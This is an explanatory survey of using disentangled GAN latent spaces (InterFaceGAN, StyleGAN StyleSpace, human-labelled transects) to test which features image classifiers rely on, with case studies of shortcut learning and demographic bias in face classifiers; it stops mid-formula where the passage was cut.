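# Using disentangled generative latent spaces to test which features an image classifier relies on

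## What test accuracy leaves out and how edited images can show it

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "glasses" and "no glasses" for photographs of faces, or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for chest X-rays. Engineers train a neural network to do this by giving it thousands of labeled pictures and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They do not specify which properties of a picture the network should use, so a glasses classifier may depend on the frames or on something that often appears with them. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find out which properties a classifier depends on by using a second network that generates pictures. They make two versions of a face that differ in one visual attribute, run both through the classifier and compare the results.

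### Logits and test accuracy

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A yes-or-no question needs only one logit, F. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns F into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 2 means 88% and a logit of 4 means 98%. The classifier answers "glasses" when F is above 0 and "no glasses" when it is below 0.

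Engineers usually test a classifier by splitting their labelled pictures at random, training on one part, and measuring the share of the rest that it classifies correctly, called the test accuracy. The test pictures are new to the network, but because the split is random, they tend to have the same statistical patterns as the training pictures, including accidental ones.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the consequence with a toy problem. They trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. A test set from the same source has the same layout, so all three rules give high accuracy on it. The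 network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other places. A rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

Real classifiers take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) found similar shortcuts in newer models: the image encoder CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

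Classifiers with the same test accuracy can still give different answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. All 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet two copies picked at random disagreed on about 16% of the test pictures. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. The test score therefore left much of the networks' behavior undetermined. The experiment does not show which features each copy used, and finding that out requires a different kind of test.

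### Two invented classifiers that both score 98%

In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 photos, 500 of people with glasses and 500 of people without. 490 of the people with glasses look older than fifty, and 490 of those without look younger. Predicting glasses from whether a person looks older than fifty would therefore give the correct label for 980 photos.

Classifiers A and B both score 98%, and each gets 20 photos wrong. Classifier A relies only on the frames, and its errors are photos too blurred to show them. Classifier B relies only on apparent age, so it gets the ten younger people with glasses and the ten older people without glasses wrong.

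Now suppose a tester has 100 pairs of sharp photos where the two photos in each pair differ only in whether the person wears glasses, and another 100 pairs where they differ only in the person's apparent age.

| | Accuracy on the 1,000 photos | Answer changes when only the frames change | Answer changes when only apparent age changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98% | 100 of 100 pairs | 0 of 100 pairs |
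| Classifier B | 98% | 0 of 100 pairs | 100 of 100 pairs |

A and B also differ in accuracy on the pairs. In a pair where only the frames change, one photo should be labeled "glasses" and the other should not. B gives both the same label, so it gets exactly one right. In a pair where only age changes, both photos have the same correct label, but B labels them differently, so it again gets one right. B's accuracy drops from 98% to 50% on either set, while A labels every photo correctly.

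Training could produce B, even though the frames predict the label perfectly and age only mostly does, because reliability is not the only thing that determines which features a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that common vision networks can rely on a side feature more than its predictive value warrants, and that making such a feature more conspicuous shifts what they rely on. How often the feature coincides with the label also matters. In one experiment in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), networks trained on zebra pictures came to rely heavily on a planted watermark only as it became more predictive. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than a quarter of the zebra pictures had a watermark.

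The original 1,000 photos already contain evidence of which feature B relies on, because B is wrong on all 20 photos where age and glasses conflict. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) bases its definition of a shortcut on such conflicts between two features. But to find them, the tester has to suspect apparent age beforehand and label it in every photo, and 20 photos is a small sample. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts and found that a shortage of conflicting examples made even choosing between models unreliable. If the two features had agreed in all 1,000 photos, there would be no conflicts to examine.

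Matched pairs avoid the shortage because the tester creates the conflict. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks, in each example, whether the output changes when it should not.

### Heat maps and tiny pixel changes

Two older kinds of test need no such pairs. A heat map colours the regions of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's score. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes one from how sensitive the score is to activity inside the network. Heat maps can reveal a shortcut that always appears in the same part of the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that has learned to associate a white square in the corner with automobiles. On pictures with the square, the peak of the heat map fell on that corner 100% of the time with Grad-CAM and 96% with a simpler saliency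 map. On pictures without the square, the peak still fell there 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with the saliency map.

That second result does not seem dependable. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier whose shortcut was a planted red patch mistook a sheep for a cow. The test image had no patch, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep.

Apparent age is a harder case because it does not occupy a separate region of the image. Much of it shows in the skin around the eyes, where spectacle frames also sit, so classifiers A and B could produce nearly the same heat map. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show three faces that received different age predictions, although all three heat maps marked the eyes. Their own method traced the youngest prediction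 to large irises and round eyes and the oldest largely to heavy wrinkles. The heat map for a photograph of a woodpecker marked the black eye and the red stripe on the head but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) argues more generally that heat maps work poorly for attributes without a location, such as size and colour, and that they show where a change would affect the score but not what that change would be.

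People can also read too much into saliency maps. In a 2020 user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, participants noticed the highlighted features and took them to be important. The study warned that the maps may draw attention away from attributes that matter but are not highlighted.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the most direct check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to depend on a planted signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and tested whether heat maps and two other types of explanation would reveal it. Heat maps could detect the tag and the stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but the blur was harder to detect. None of the methods was reliable when the tester did not know, and some heat maps indicated a dependence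 in classifiers that had none. In a study with 200 participants, no explanation helped people who had received no hint.

To judge the heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues first edited images to find out which classifiers depended on the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the classifier switched its answer to the class associated with that signal. They counted a classifier as dependent if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

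Tiny pixel changes are poorly suited to showing which features a classifier relies on. An adversarial example is a picture with slight alterations, often too small to see, that push the classifier to a wrong answer. It proves that the classifier is fragile, but the original and altered pictures look alike, so the tester can't name a property that caused the error. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) similarly criticize pixel-level testing in general because it usually leaves a picture's meaningful attributes unchanged, and so reveals little about how the classifier responds when they vary.

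### Producing the pairs with a generator

Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray is easier than making a face look twenty years older without changing the person's identity, the pose, the lighting or the glasses. The second network helps with the harder edit. It is a generator, a model that turns a vector (a list of numbers) into an image.

Much of the work on this kind of testing uses generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training a GAN involves two networks, a generator G that turns a vector of random numbers z into a picture and a discriminator D that outputs the probability that a picture is real. One or more training steps adjust D to raise its output for real pictures and lower it for generated ones. Then a step adjusts G to raise D's output for generated pictures, and the cycle repeats.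 D's steps increase the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), where x is a real picture, and G's steps decrease it.

They also proved that, with enough capacity and a discriminator D that reaches its optimum in every round, the generated pictures end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and the best D can do is output one half for every picture. This guarantee does not hold for practical networks. A generator can, for example, collapse and turn many different vectors into the same picture.

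After training, the tester keeps only G. The set of vectors it can turn into pictures is its latent space, and neighbouring vectors tend to give similar pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one vector to another, the generated handwritten digits changed gradually from one shape to the next. If some direction in the latent space corresponds to "older", a small step along it should age a generated face. A step meant to change one visual attribute and leave the rest alone is a latent edit. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) was an early study to use such edits, changing single characteristics of generated faces and measuring the effect on a smile classifier.

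Write s for the starting vector, d for the edit and F for the logit of the tested classifier. The measurement is

F(G(s + d)) − F(G(s)).

If the original face gets a logit of 3 and the edited face gets −1, the logit has changed by −4 and the classifier's answer has changed from "glasses" to "no glasses". Testers prefer the logit to the probability because, near 0 and 1, the probability barely changes even when the logit changes a lot. A fall in the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, while an equal fall from 2 to −2 lowers it by 76.

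This is an ordinary experiment in which G and F stay fixed and only d varies, so d must be responsible for the difference. *Explaining in Style* averages such differences over many images and notes that the average may count as an estimate of a causal effect. But it is uncertain what d changed in the picture. The generator also learned from photographs, and if older people in them mostly wore glasses, a step towards "older" may add glasses to the face. Classifier A's output would then change after an "age" edit, and the classifier would appear to depend on age.

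The method therefore needs disentanglement, meaning that each latent dimension controls only one visual attribute. Chen and colleagues accept that no generator's latent space achieves this perfectly. They chose StyleGAN, a GAN whose inner spaces separate attributes comparatively well, over diffusion models. Diffusion models produce high-quality pictures, but Chen and colleagues judge that they take more computation to run and lack this separation.

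### Influential, task-relevant and spurious features

A feature is influential if editing it shifts the classifier's output past a chosen threshold. With a low enough threshold, nearly every feature counts as influential. Every working classifier has some influential features, so a large change in the logit is not in itself a fault. A glasses detector, for example, would be useless if it did not react to glasses. The tester wants to know which features are influential.

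A feature is task-relevant if changing it can change the correct label. Spectacle frames, for example, are task-relevant when the task is to detect glasses. An influential feature that is not task-relevant is spurious. In the invented example, classifier A relies on frames, which are task-relevant, while classifier B relies on apparent age, which is spurious. Chen and colleagues show that a real glasses classifier can have influential features of both kinds. Theirs responded to edits of the glasses, but edits to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight also lowered its confidence, and some of these edits made it give the wrong answer.

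To call a feature spurious, the tester must be sure that the edited picture still deserves the original picture's label, a condition called label preservation. If an edit to the eyebrows also erased a thin wire frame, a glasses classifier that correctly changed its answer would appear to have made a mistake. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Spectacle frames, for example, would be spurious for a classifier that estimates age.

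## Changing one facial attribute at a time, 2019 to 2023

Early audits of this kind used pictures of faces. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos, came with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as beards, makeup and smiling, and GANs could already generate convincing portraits. Finding the right edit was harder because a GAN learns from unlabelled photos, and no number in its latent vector is reserved for age or glasses. A tester who wants an older face has to find which combination of numbers to change.

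### Finding the direction for an attribute

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a linear classifier to find such combinations. They generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors of 512 numbers each and scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using a network they had trained on CelebA. For each attribute they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the network was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people. They then fitted a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space, to separate the high-scoring faces from the low-scoring ones.

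The edit follows the hyperplane's normal vector n, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. For a latent vector s, the product nᵀs (multiply the matching entries and add them up) is the signed distance from the boundary, for example positive on the "glasses" side and negative on the other. The latent edit is d = αn, and the edited picture is G(s + αn). Because nᵀn = 1, the edit changes the signed distance by exactly α.

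These attributes divided the latent space along nearly flat boundaries, though attributes need not do so. In PGGAN, a GAN that preceded StyleGAN, every hyperplane classified held-out extreme faces with over 95% accuracy and the remaining 480,000 faces with over 75%. Edits worked best near the boundary, and after long steps the face no longer looked like the same person.

The directions for two attributes often overlap. Let n₁ be the direction for age and n₂ the direction for gender. A step of α along n₁ also changes the gender distance by α(n₁ᵀn₂), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In PGGAN they were not, and a woman's face tended to become male as it aged. Shen and colleagues removed the overlap by moving along

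n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

instead. The product of this vector with n₂ is n₁ᵀn₂ − n₁ᵀn₂ = 0, so the gender distance stays the same. In two dimensions, with n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (1, 0), the overlap is 0.6 and the new direction is (0, 0.8). A step along it leaves the first coordinate alone, but it raises the age distance by only 0.64 instead of 1, so the same amount of ageing takes a longer step.

However, an edit along one attribute's direction can change other attributes even when the directions are perpendicular. Shen and colleagues found that the directions were already almost perpendicular in W, a second latent space in StyleGAN, so the projection had almost nothing to remove. Ageing a face in W still raised its glasses score by 0.20, while its age score rose by 0.54.

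Side effects also differ between generators, since correlations in the training photos tend to reappear in the latent space. Smile and gender were uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ, the photos used to train PGGAN, but correlated in FFHQ, the Flickr portraits used to train StyleGAN. A step towards "male" lowered the smile score by 0.07 in PGGAN and by 0.24 in StyleGAN's original latent space. A test of whether a smile detector depends on gender could therefore give different results for the same detector, depending on the generator.

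### A smile classifier and edited faces

Denton and colleagues ran such a test on a smile classifier in 2019. They also used normal vectors, but computed them from labelled CelebA photos. To find a latent vector for each photo, they trained an encoder network on generated pictures to predict the latent vector behind each one. For each attribute, they took 800 latent vectors from photos with the attribute and 800 from photos without it, and fitted a linear classifier to 80% of them. They made smiling equally common in both groups so that the direction for beards, for example, would not include a smile.

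They also balanced the groups on CelebA's "Male" label but chose not to edit faces along it. They argued that edits based on a binary label for celebrity photos would produce a bundle of stereotyped features and seem to endorse those stereotypes. They recommended editing more objective characteristics, such as facial hair.

The tested classifier was 89.3% accurate. Denton and colleagues measured how much a step of length 1 changed the predicted probability of a smile, and how often it changed the predicted class. The percentages below are shares of the faces that the classifier had put in the starting class.

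| Direction of the edit | "Not smiling" became "smiling" | "Smiling" became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

The classifier's predictions changed mostly in one direction, which would be unlikely if the edits had only disturbed the images at random. Removing a beard also had roughly the opposite effect of adding one.

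The classifier's errors on real photos fit this pattern. It missed 13.0% of the smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on faces without one. Among people who were not smiling, it wrongly labeled 19.0% of those with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of the rest. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the generator was also trained on CelebA, so its edits could carry the same correlations as the photos.

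Denton and colleagues inspected the edited faces to check whether the edits had preserved the label. Expressions looked unchanged for most attributes, including age and makeup. The "high cheekbones" edit visibly changed the mouth, so they concluded that they could not infer anything about bias from its effect on the classifier.

The edits still had some side effects that did not involve the smile. The makeup edit sometimes removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. It turned 12.4% of the "not smiling" answers into "smiling", and the "no beard" edit turned 11.8%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of makeup from that of a missing beard. Denton and colleagues acknowledged that their generator did not cleanly disentangle every attribute, and listed human raters first among their next steps.

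### Transects

The first large audit to use human raters in this way re-examined a well-known result about gender classifiers from the 2018 study *Gender Shades*. In that study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photos from the websites of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, reports that the systems misclassified under 1% of lighter-skinned men, 7% of lighter-skinned women, 12% of darker-skinned men and 35% of darker-skinned women.

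Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, pointed out that these photos contain almost no light-skinned women with short hair and very few men with long hair. Skin colour and hair length therefore vary together, and an error caused by short hair can look like an error caused by dark skin. They called such studies observational because the researcher does not control the attributes.

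They also criticized earlier audits that used generators, naming the one by Denton and colleagues, for assuming that the generator can change one attribute at a time. They argued that this would require unbiased training photos, which almost never exist. They instead accepted imperfect edits and had people measure what else had changed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues began with 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2 and paid people to label them. Shen and colleagues had used a network to label faces, but if a network tends to rate short-haired faces as male, directions fitted to its labels would have the same bias. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a hyperplane for each attribute to the human labels. They used the generator's internal style values because attributes were easier to separate there than in the random input vector.

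They then aimed to replace each normal vector with a direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes, which extends the projection above from one unwanted attribute to several. Before they added this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, an effect that disappeared from their example pictures afterward. Followed literally, however, their published pseudocode makes each direction perpendicular only to the attributes earlier in the list and leaves the first direction unchanged, so some overlap may have survived.

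The edited faces come in grids called transects. To make one, Balakrishnan and colleagues moved a random latent vector to a point where the hyperplanes for skin colour, hair length and gender intersect, then set each attribute to one of two values. This produced eight faces that should match in everything else, one for each combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and female or male appearance. The researchers made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 faces.

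Five people labelled each face for seven attributes (gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and hair length) and for how fake it looked. The 520,000 labels, including those for the 5,000 initial faces, took about ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. The labels overrode the intended values, so a face meant to be a woman counted as male if the annotators saw a man. "Gender" here means perceived gender, since the faces don't belong to real people. After removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 faces.

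With perfect transects, the effect of long hair would simply be the error rate on long-haired faces minus the error rate on short-haired ones. To allow for imperfect edits, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from all the labelled attributes together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong, and each x is 1 if the face has a certain attribute, such as a beard or dark skin, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β of an attribute is the change in the log odds of an error when that attribute is present and the other labels stay the same. A β of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate of 5% to about 12.5%. Statisticians call this a covariate-adjusted estimate. It measures a causal effect only if the formula fits the data reasonably well, the labels include every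 attribute that matters, and the attribute under study does not cause any of the others in the formula.

### Hair length instead of skin colour

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained and tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. They avoided commercial systems because companies can change them without notice. On a rebuilt version of the parliament photos, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group, as the commercial systems had.

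In the transects, errors were still more common on women than on men, and on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but changing the skin tone had no consistent effect within groups of the same gender and hair length. In the regression, facial hair had the largest coefficients. Gender, hair length, makeup and age also had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

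The two methods agreed on gender and disagreed on skin colour. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the link between hair length and skin colour in the parliament photos. In their account, the classifiers relied on hair length to assign gender, and an analysis that ignores hair can mistake this for a bias concerning dark-skinned women. A developer going by the parliament photos would add more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training set, while one going by the transects would add long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

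The result does not overturn *Gender Shades*, because it concerns two research classifiers, and the commercial systems may have relied on other features. The errors on the parliament photos are also still real for the women in them. A classifier that fails on short-haired women will make more errors on a group in which short hair is common, whether or not skin colour is the cause.

The size of the gender gap also depends partly on the classifiers' cut-off, which engineers can change without retraining. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a cut-off of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. Moving the cut-off of a two-way classifier reduces errors on one class and increases them on the other.

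### What human labels can correct

Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, perhaps because long-haired men in the training photos tend to have one. A beard makes a face easier to recognise as male, which may explain why longer hair did not raise the error rate on men. The annotators had labelled facial hair, so the regression can correct for this by comparing long-haired and short-haired men with the same amount of beard. It needs enough examples of each combination, because no adjustment could have separated the two attributes if every long-haired man had also come out bearded.

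A worse problem was that edits turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the labels, which did not cover earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. They warned that a gender classifier might use the earrings to do unusually well on dark-skinned women. That would hide the kind of error that *Gender Shades* had reported, so the finding of no skin-colour effect is the one most vulnerable to this flaw. The experiment did not measure how much the earrings affected the results.

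Once someone spots a side effect, later rounds can add it to the list of labels and remove it from the edits. But this works only for attributes that somebody thought to label and changes that people can see. Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that even subtle flaws in a generated picture can sway a classifier. They removed the faces that looked fake to annotators, but this doesn't protect against flaws that annotators miss.

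Adjusting for more labels can also remove part of the effect a tester wants to measure. Beards and makeup were correlated with gender in the transects, as they are in ordinary photos. The regression holds both fixed, so its gender coefficient leaves out any effect gender has through them. That suits a tester interested in the remaining facial features, but not one who wants the total difference between men and women.

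### From single faces to pairs

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the design to systems that decide whether two photos show the same person. Such a system turns each face into a vector and accepts the pair as a match if the two vectors are similar enough. It can err by rejecting two photos of the same person or by accepting photos of two different people.

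Generated faces have no true identity against which to check a recognition model's answer. Making a face look older should not change who the person is, but Shen and colleagues had used a face recognition model to compare faces before and after editing and found that it did. On a scale from 0 (same identity) to 1, ageing changed identity by 0.53 in PGGAN and by 0.28 in StyleGAN's W space. A recognition model cannot judge identity in a test of recognition models, so Liang and colleagues asked people to judge it.

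They used EG3D, a GAN that controls head pose separately. From each of 100 starting faces they made six versions, one for each combination of two genders and three races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied each version's pose, lighting, expression and age one at a time, which gave 10,200 faces. To find the directions for race and gender, they went back to using labels from a public classifier, a practice Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided, and relied on human checks afterwards.

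They formed 48,000 pairs from these faces. Of these, 12,000 were meant to show the same person twice, and 36,000 were meant to show two different people of the same race and gender. Nine annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the other five as the correct answer. Including the labels for single faces, they collected 555,000 annotations.

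The three recognition models they tested came from academic research, and each had learned from a different collection of photos. All three made the fewest errors on White men and women. The details varied with the attribute that changed between the two pictures:

- When the pose changed, all three models showed marked differences by race, and one did significantly worse on Black women.
- When the expression changed, all three did best on White men.
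- When the apparent age changed, all three did worst on Black men.
- When the lighting changed, performance was fairly even across groups, although one model did clearly worse on Black and East Asian women.

Differences by gender were less consistent. Overall, changes in pose and expression affected the models more than changes in age and lighting.

These results are consistent with the negligible effect of skin colour in the transects, because the task is different and moving a face from one racial group to another changes far more than its skin tone.

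A generator alone could produce such a gap. If it drew Black faces with less variety than White ones, two "different" Black people would look more alike, and any recognition model would confuse them more often. The annotators' ratings count against this explanation, because people judged pairs to be equally similar in every demographic group. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) relied on the same human checks when it reused the faces to test CLIP, and it named the set CausalFace.

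The ratings also have weaknesses. People tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. Annotators may also have matched faces by hairstyle, which often stayed nearly identical when the generator changed something else. The trends were similar when the researchers removed the hair from the pictures.

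## Style channels and the limits of disentanglement, 2019 to 2021

The early face audits edited images by moving along directions that mixed many latent numbers, and the edits often had side effects. StyleGAN2, the generator used for the transects, also computes thousands of more specialised numbers when it generates an image. Changing one of them can turn hair gray or add lipstick with little visible effect on the rest of the face. The reliability of tests that use such edits depends on how well these numbers separate attributes, and on whether the training photos contain enough information to separate them.

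### From random numbers to style channels

StyleGAN2 starts from z, a vector of 512 random numbers. A small network, eight layers deep in the original StyleGAN, converts z into another 512-number vector, w. Each layer of the main network then computes its own style values s by multiplying w by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant vector. The possible vectors z, w and s make up the spaces Z, W and S. S is also called StyleSpace, and each of its dimensions is a style channel.

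Converting z to w can make attributes easier to change separately. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained why using the example of training photos that contain no long-haired men. The generator learns to match its training photos, so random draws of z should never produce a long-haired man. Z follows a fixed distribution and can't leave a gap for the missing combination, so its directions for hair length and masculinity curve, and a straight step towards longer hair can change both. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so it can contain a gap and keep the directions straight. Karras and colleagues expected training to favour this, since realistic pictures should be easier to generate from attributes that are already separate.

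The main network starts with a 4×4 grid and increases the resolution to 1024×1024 pixels. To see what the layers control, Karras and colleagues copied the styles of some layers from one face into another. The coarse layers (4×4 and 8×8) transferred pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. The middle layers (16×16 and 32×32) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine layers, from 64×64 upwards, mainly transferred colours and fine texture.

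Inside the network, the picture exists as feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern occurs. A layer makes each new feature map by adding up the old ones with learned weights. In StyleGAN2, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, made each style value multiply all the weights attached to one old map. The layer then rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. If old map i has weight aᵢ and style value sᵢ, its final weight is

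sᵢaᵢ / √(s₁²a₁² + s₂²a₂² + …).

Suppose a new feature map combines two old ones with weights 3 and 4. With both style values at 1, the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first style value changes them to 0.83 and 0.55. Raising one channel's style value therefore lowers the weights on the others, so even a single-channel edit is not completely isolated inside the network.

In the 1024-pixel model, S has 9,088 channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the steps that convert feature maps into colours. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed the 3,040 colour channels at random and found that this altered colour over large areas but no shapes or specific facial attributes. The search for single-attribute edits therefore concerns the feature-map channels.

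### Scoring how well a space separates attributes

Wu and colleagues compared Z, W and S using three scores from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. To compute them, a researcher trains one predictor per attribute, which takes the latent vector as its input, and records how important each latent dimension is to each prediction. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of dimension i's importance that goes to attribute j, and K the number of attributes. The disentanglement of dimension i is

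Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A dimension's score, Dᵢ, equals 1 if the dimension helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. If there are four attributes, a dimension that helps equally with two and not at all with the other two scores 0.5. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each dimension's importance.

Completeness applies the same calculation to each attribute, and equals 1 if only one dimension contributes to predicting it. Ten dimensions that each respond only to smiling would be perfectly disentangled but incomplete. Informativeness measures how well the predictors recover the attributes. Eastwood and Williams used prediction error, while Wu and colleagues used accuracy, so a higher score is better in their version.

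Eastwood and Williams designed the scores for synthetic images with known attributes. The true attributes of StyleGAN2 faces are unknown, so Wu and colleagues used 40 classifiers trained on CelebA to label 500,000 generated faces. They kept the 31 attributes that the classifiers marked as present in at least 5% of the faces and absent in at least 5%. For each attribute, they took only the 2% of faces with the highest logits and the 2% with the lowest, and used half of these to train the predictors and half to test them.

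| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S contain almost the same information about the attributes, but S separates the attributes better. This is probably because each number in W affects the style values of every layer, whereas each style channel acts on only one feature map.

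The ranking is more dependable than the scores. In a second comparison, Wu and colleagues fed a different random w to each layer, which made the faces less natural and left only 25 usable attributes. S again scored higher than the other space, but its disentanglement score fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Scores also depend on the predictor used to compute them. Eastwood and Williams scored InfoGAN, an earlier GAN, at 0.75 with a linear predictor and at 0.91 with a random forest.

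### Predicting an attribute is not the same as changing it

A score of 0.75 describes how well style channels predict attributes in unedited generated faces. It does not measure the effect of changing one channel alone. All 9,088 style values are computed from the same 512 numbers, w, so many of them vary together. A channel can predict glasses because it varies with another channel that controls them, and changing it alone might then not affect the glasses. Changing a single channel also generally creates a combination of style values that no w would produce, so statistics from unedited faces are an uncertain guide to the effect of the change.

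Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a gap of this kind in language models. They labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for internal features that matched each concept. The features scored high on disentanglement because most were sensitive to only one concept. Yet when they changed the top feature for one concept, several other concepts often changed too. Image generators may behave differently, but the result gives reason to doubt that this score can predict the side effects of an edit.

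Wu and colleagues also proposed a measure based on actual edits, Attribute Dependency. They edit a face towards a target attribute t, such as gray hair, and use the CelebA classifiers to see how much every other attribute has changed:

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ Δlᵢ / σ(lᵢ)].

The sum runs over the k attributes other than t. Δlᵢ is the change in the logit for attribute i, σ(lᵢ) is that logit's standard deviation over many generated faces, and E is the average over the edited faces. Δlᵢ has to be the absolute change, since otherwise a rise in one attribute could cancel a fall in another. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change instead of the mean.

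For a tester, max-AD is more useful than mean-AD. Suppose an edit meant to change age also adds glasses, raising the glasses logit by one standard deviation, and leaves the other 29 non-target attributes unchanged. Its mean-AD is 1/30, or about 0.03, while its max-AD is 1. That side effect is enough to make a glasses classifier seem to depend on age.

Wu and colleagues compared single-channel edits with InterFaceGAN and with GANSpace, which looks for the main directions of variation without labels. They set the step sizes so that each method moved the target logit by the same amount. They included control faces that differed only in random fine detail, because even that changes the classifiers' outputs slightly. On the three attributes they tested (gender, gray hair and lipstick), the single-channel edits had lower mean-AD and max-AD at every strength.

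However, these classifiers may also rely on shortcuts. Wu and colleagues reported that the lipstick classifier might miss lipstick on a man, and that the gray-hair classifier might miss gray hair on a woman. They therefore used the change in the logit instead of the predicted label. This helps when a face is misclassified before the edit, but if the lipstick classifier responds partly to femininity, an edit that changes only gender will still appear to change lipstick. The measurement also misses side effects that none of the classifiers covers, just as the human labels for the transects missed the earrings.

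### Attributes without a channel of their own

To find a channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues collected faces that have it and looked for style values that were consistently unusual in them. They expressed each style value as its distance from the average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. They then ranked the channels by

θ = |μ| / σ,

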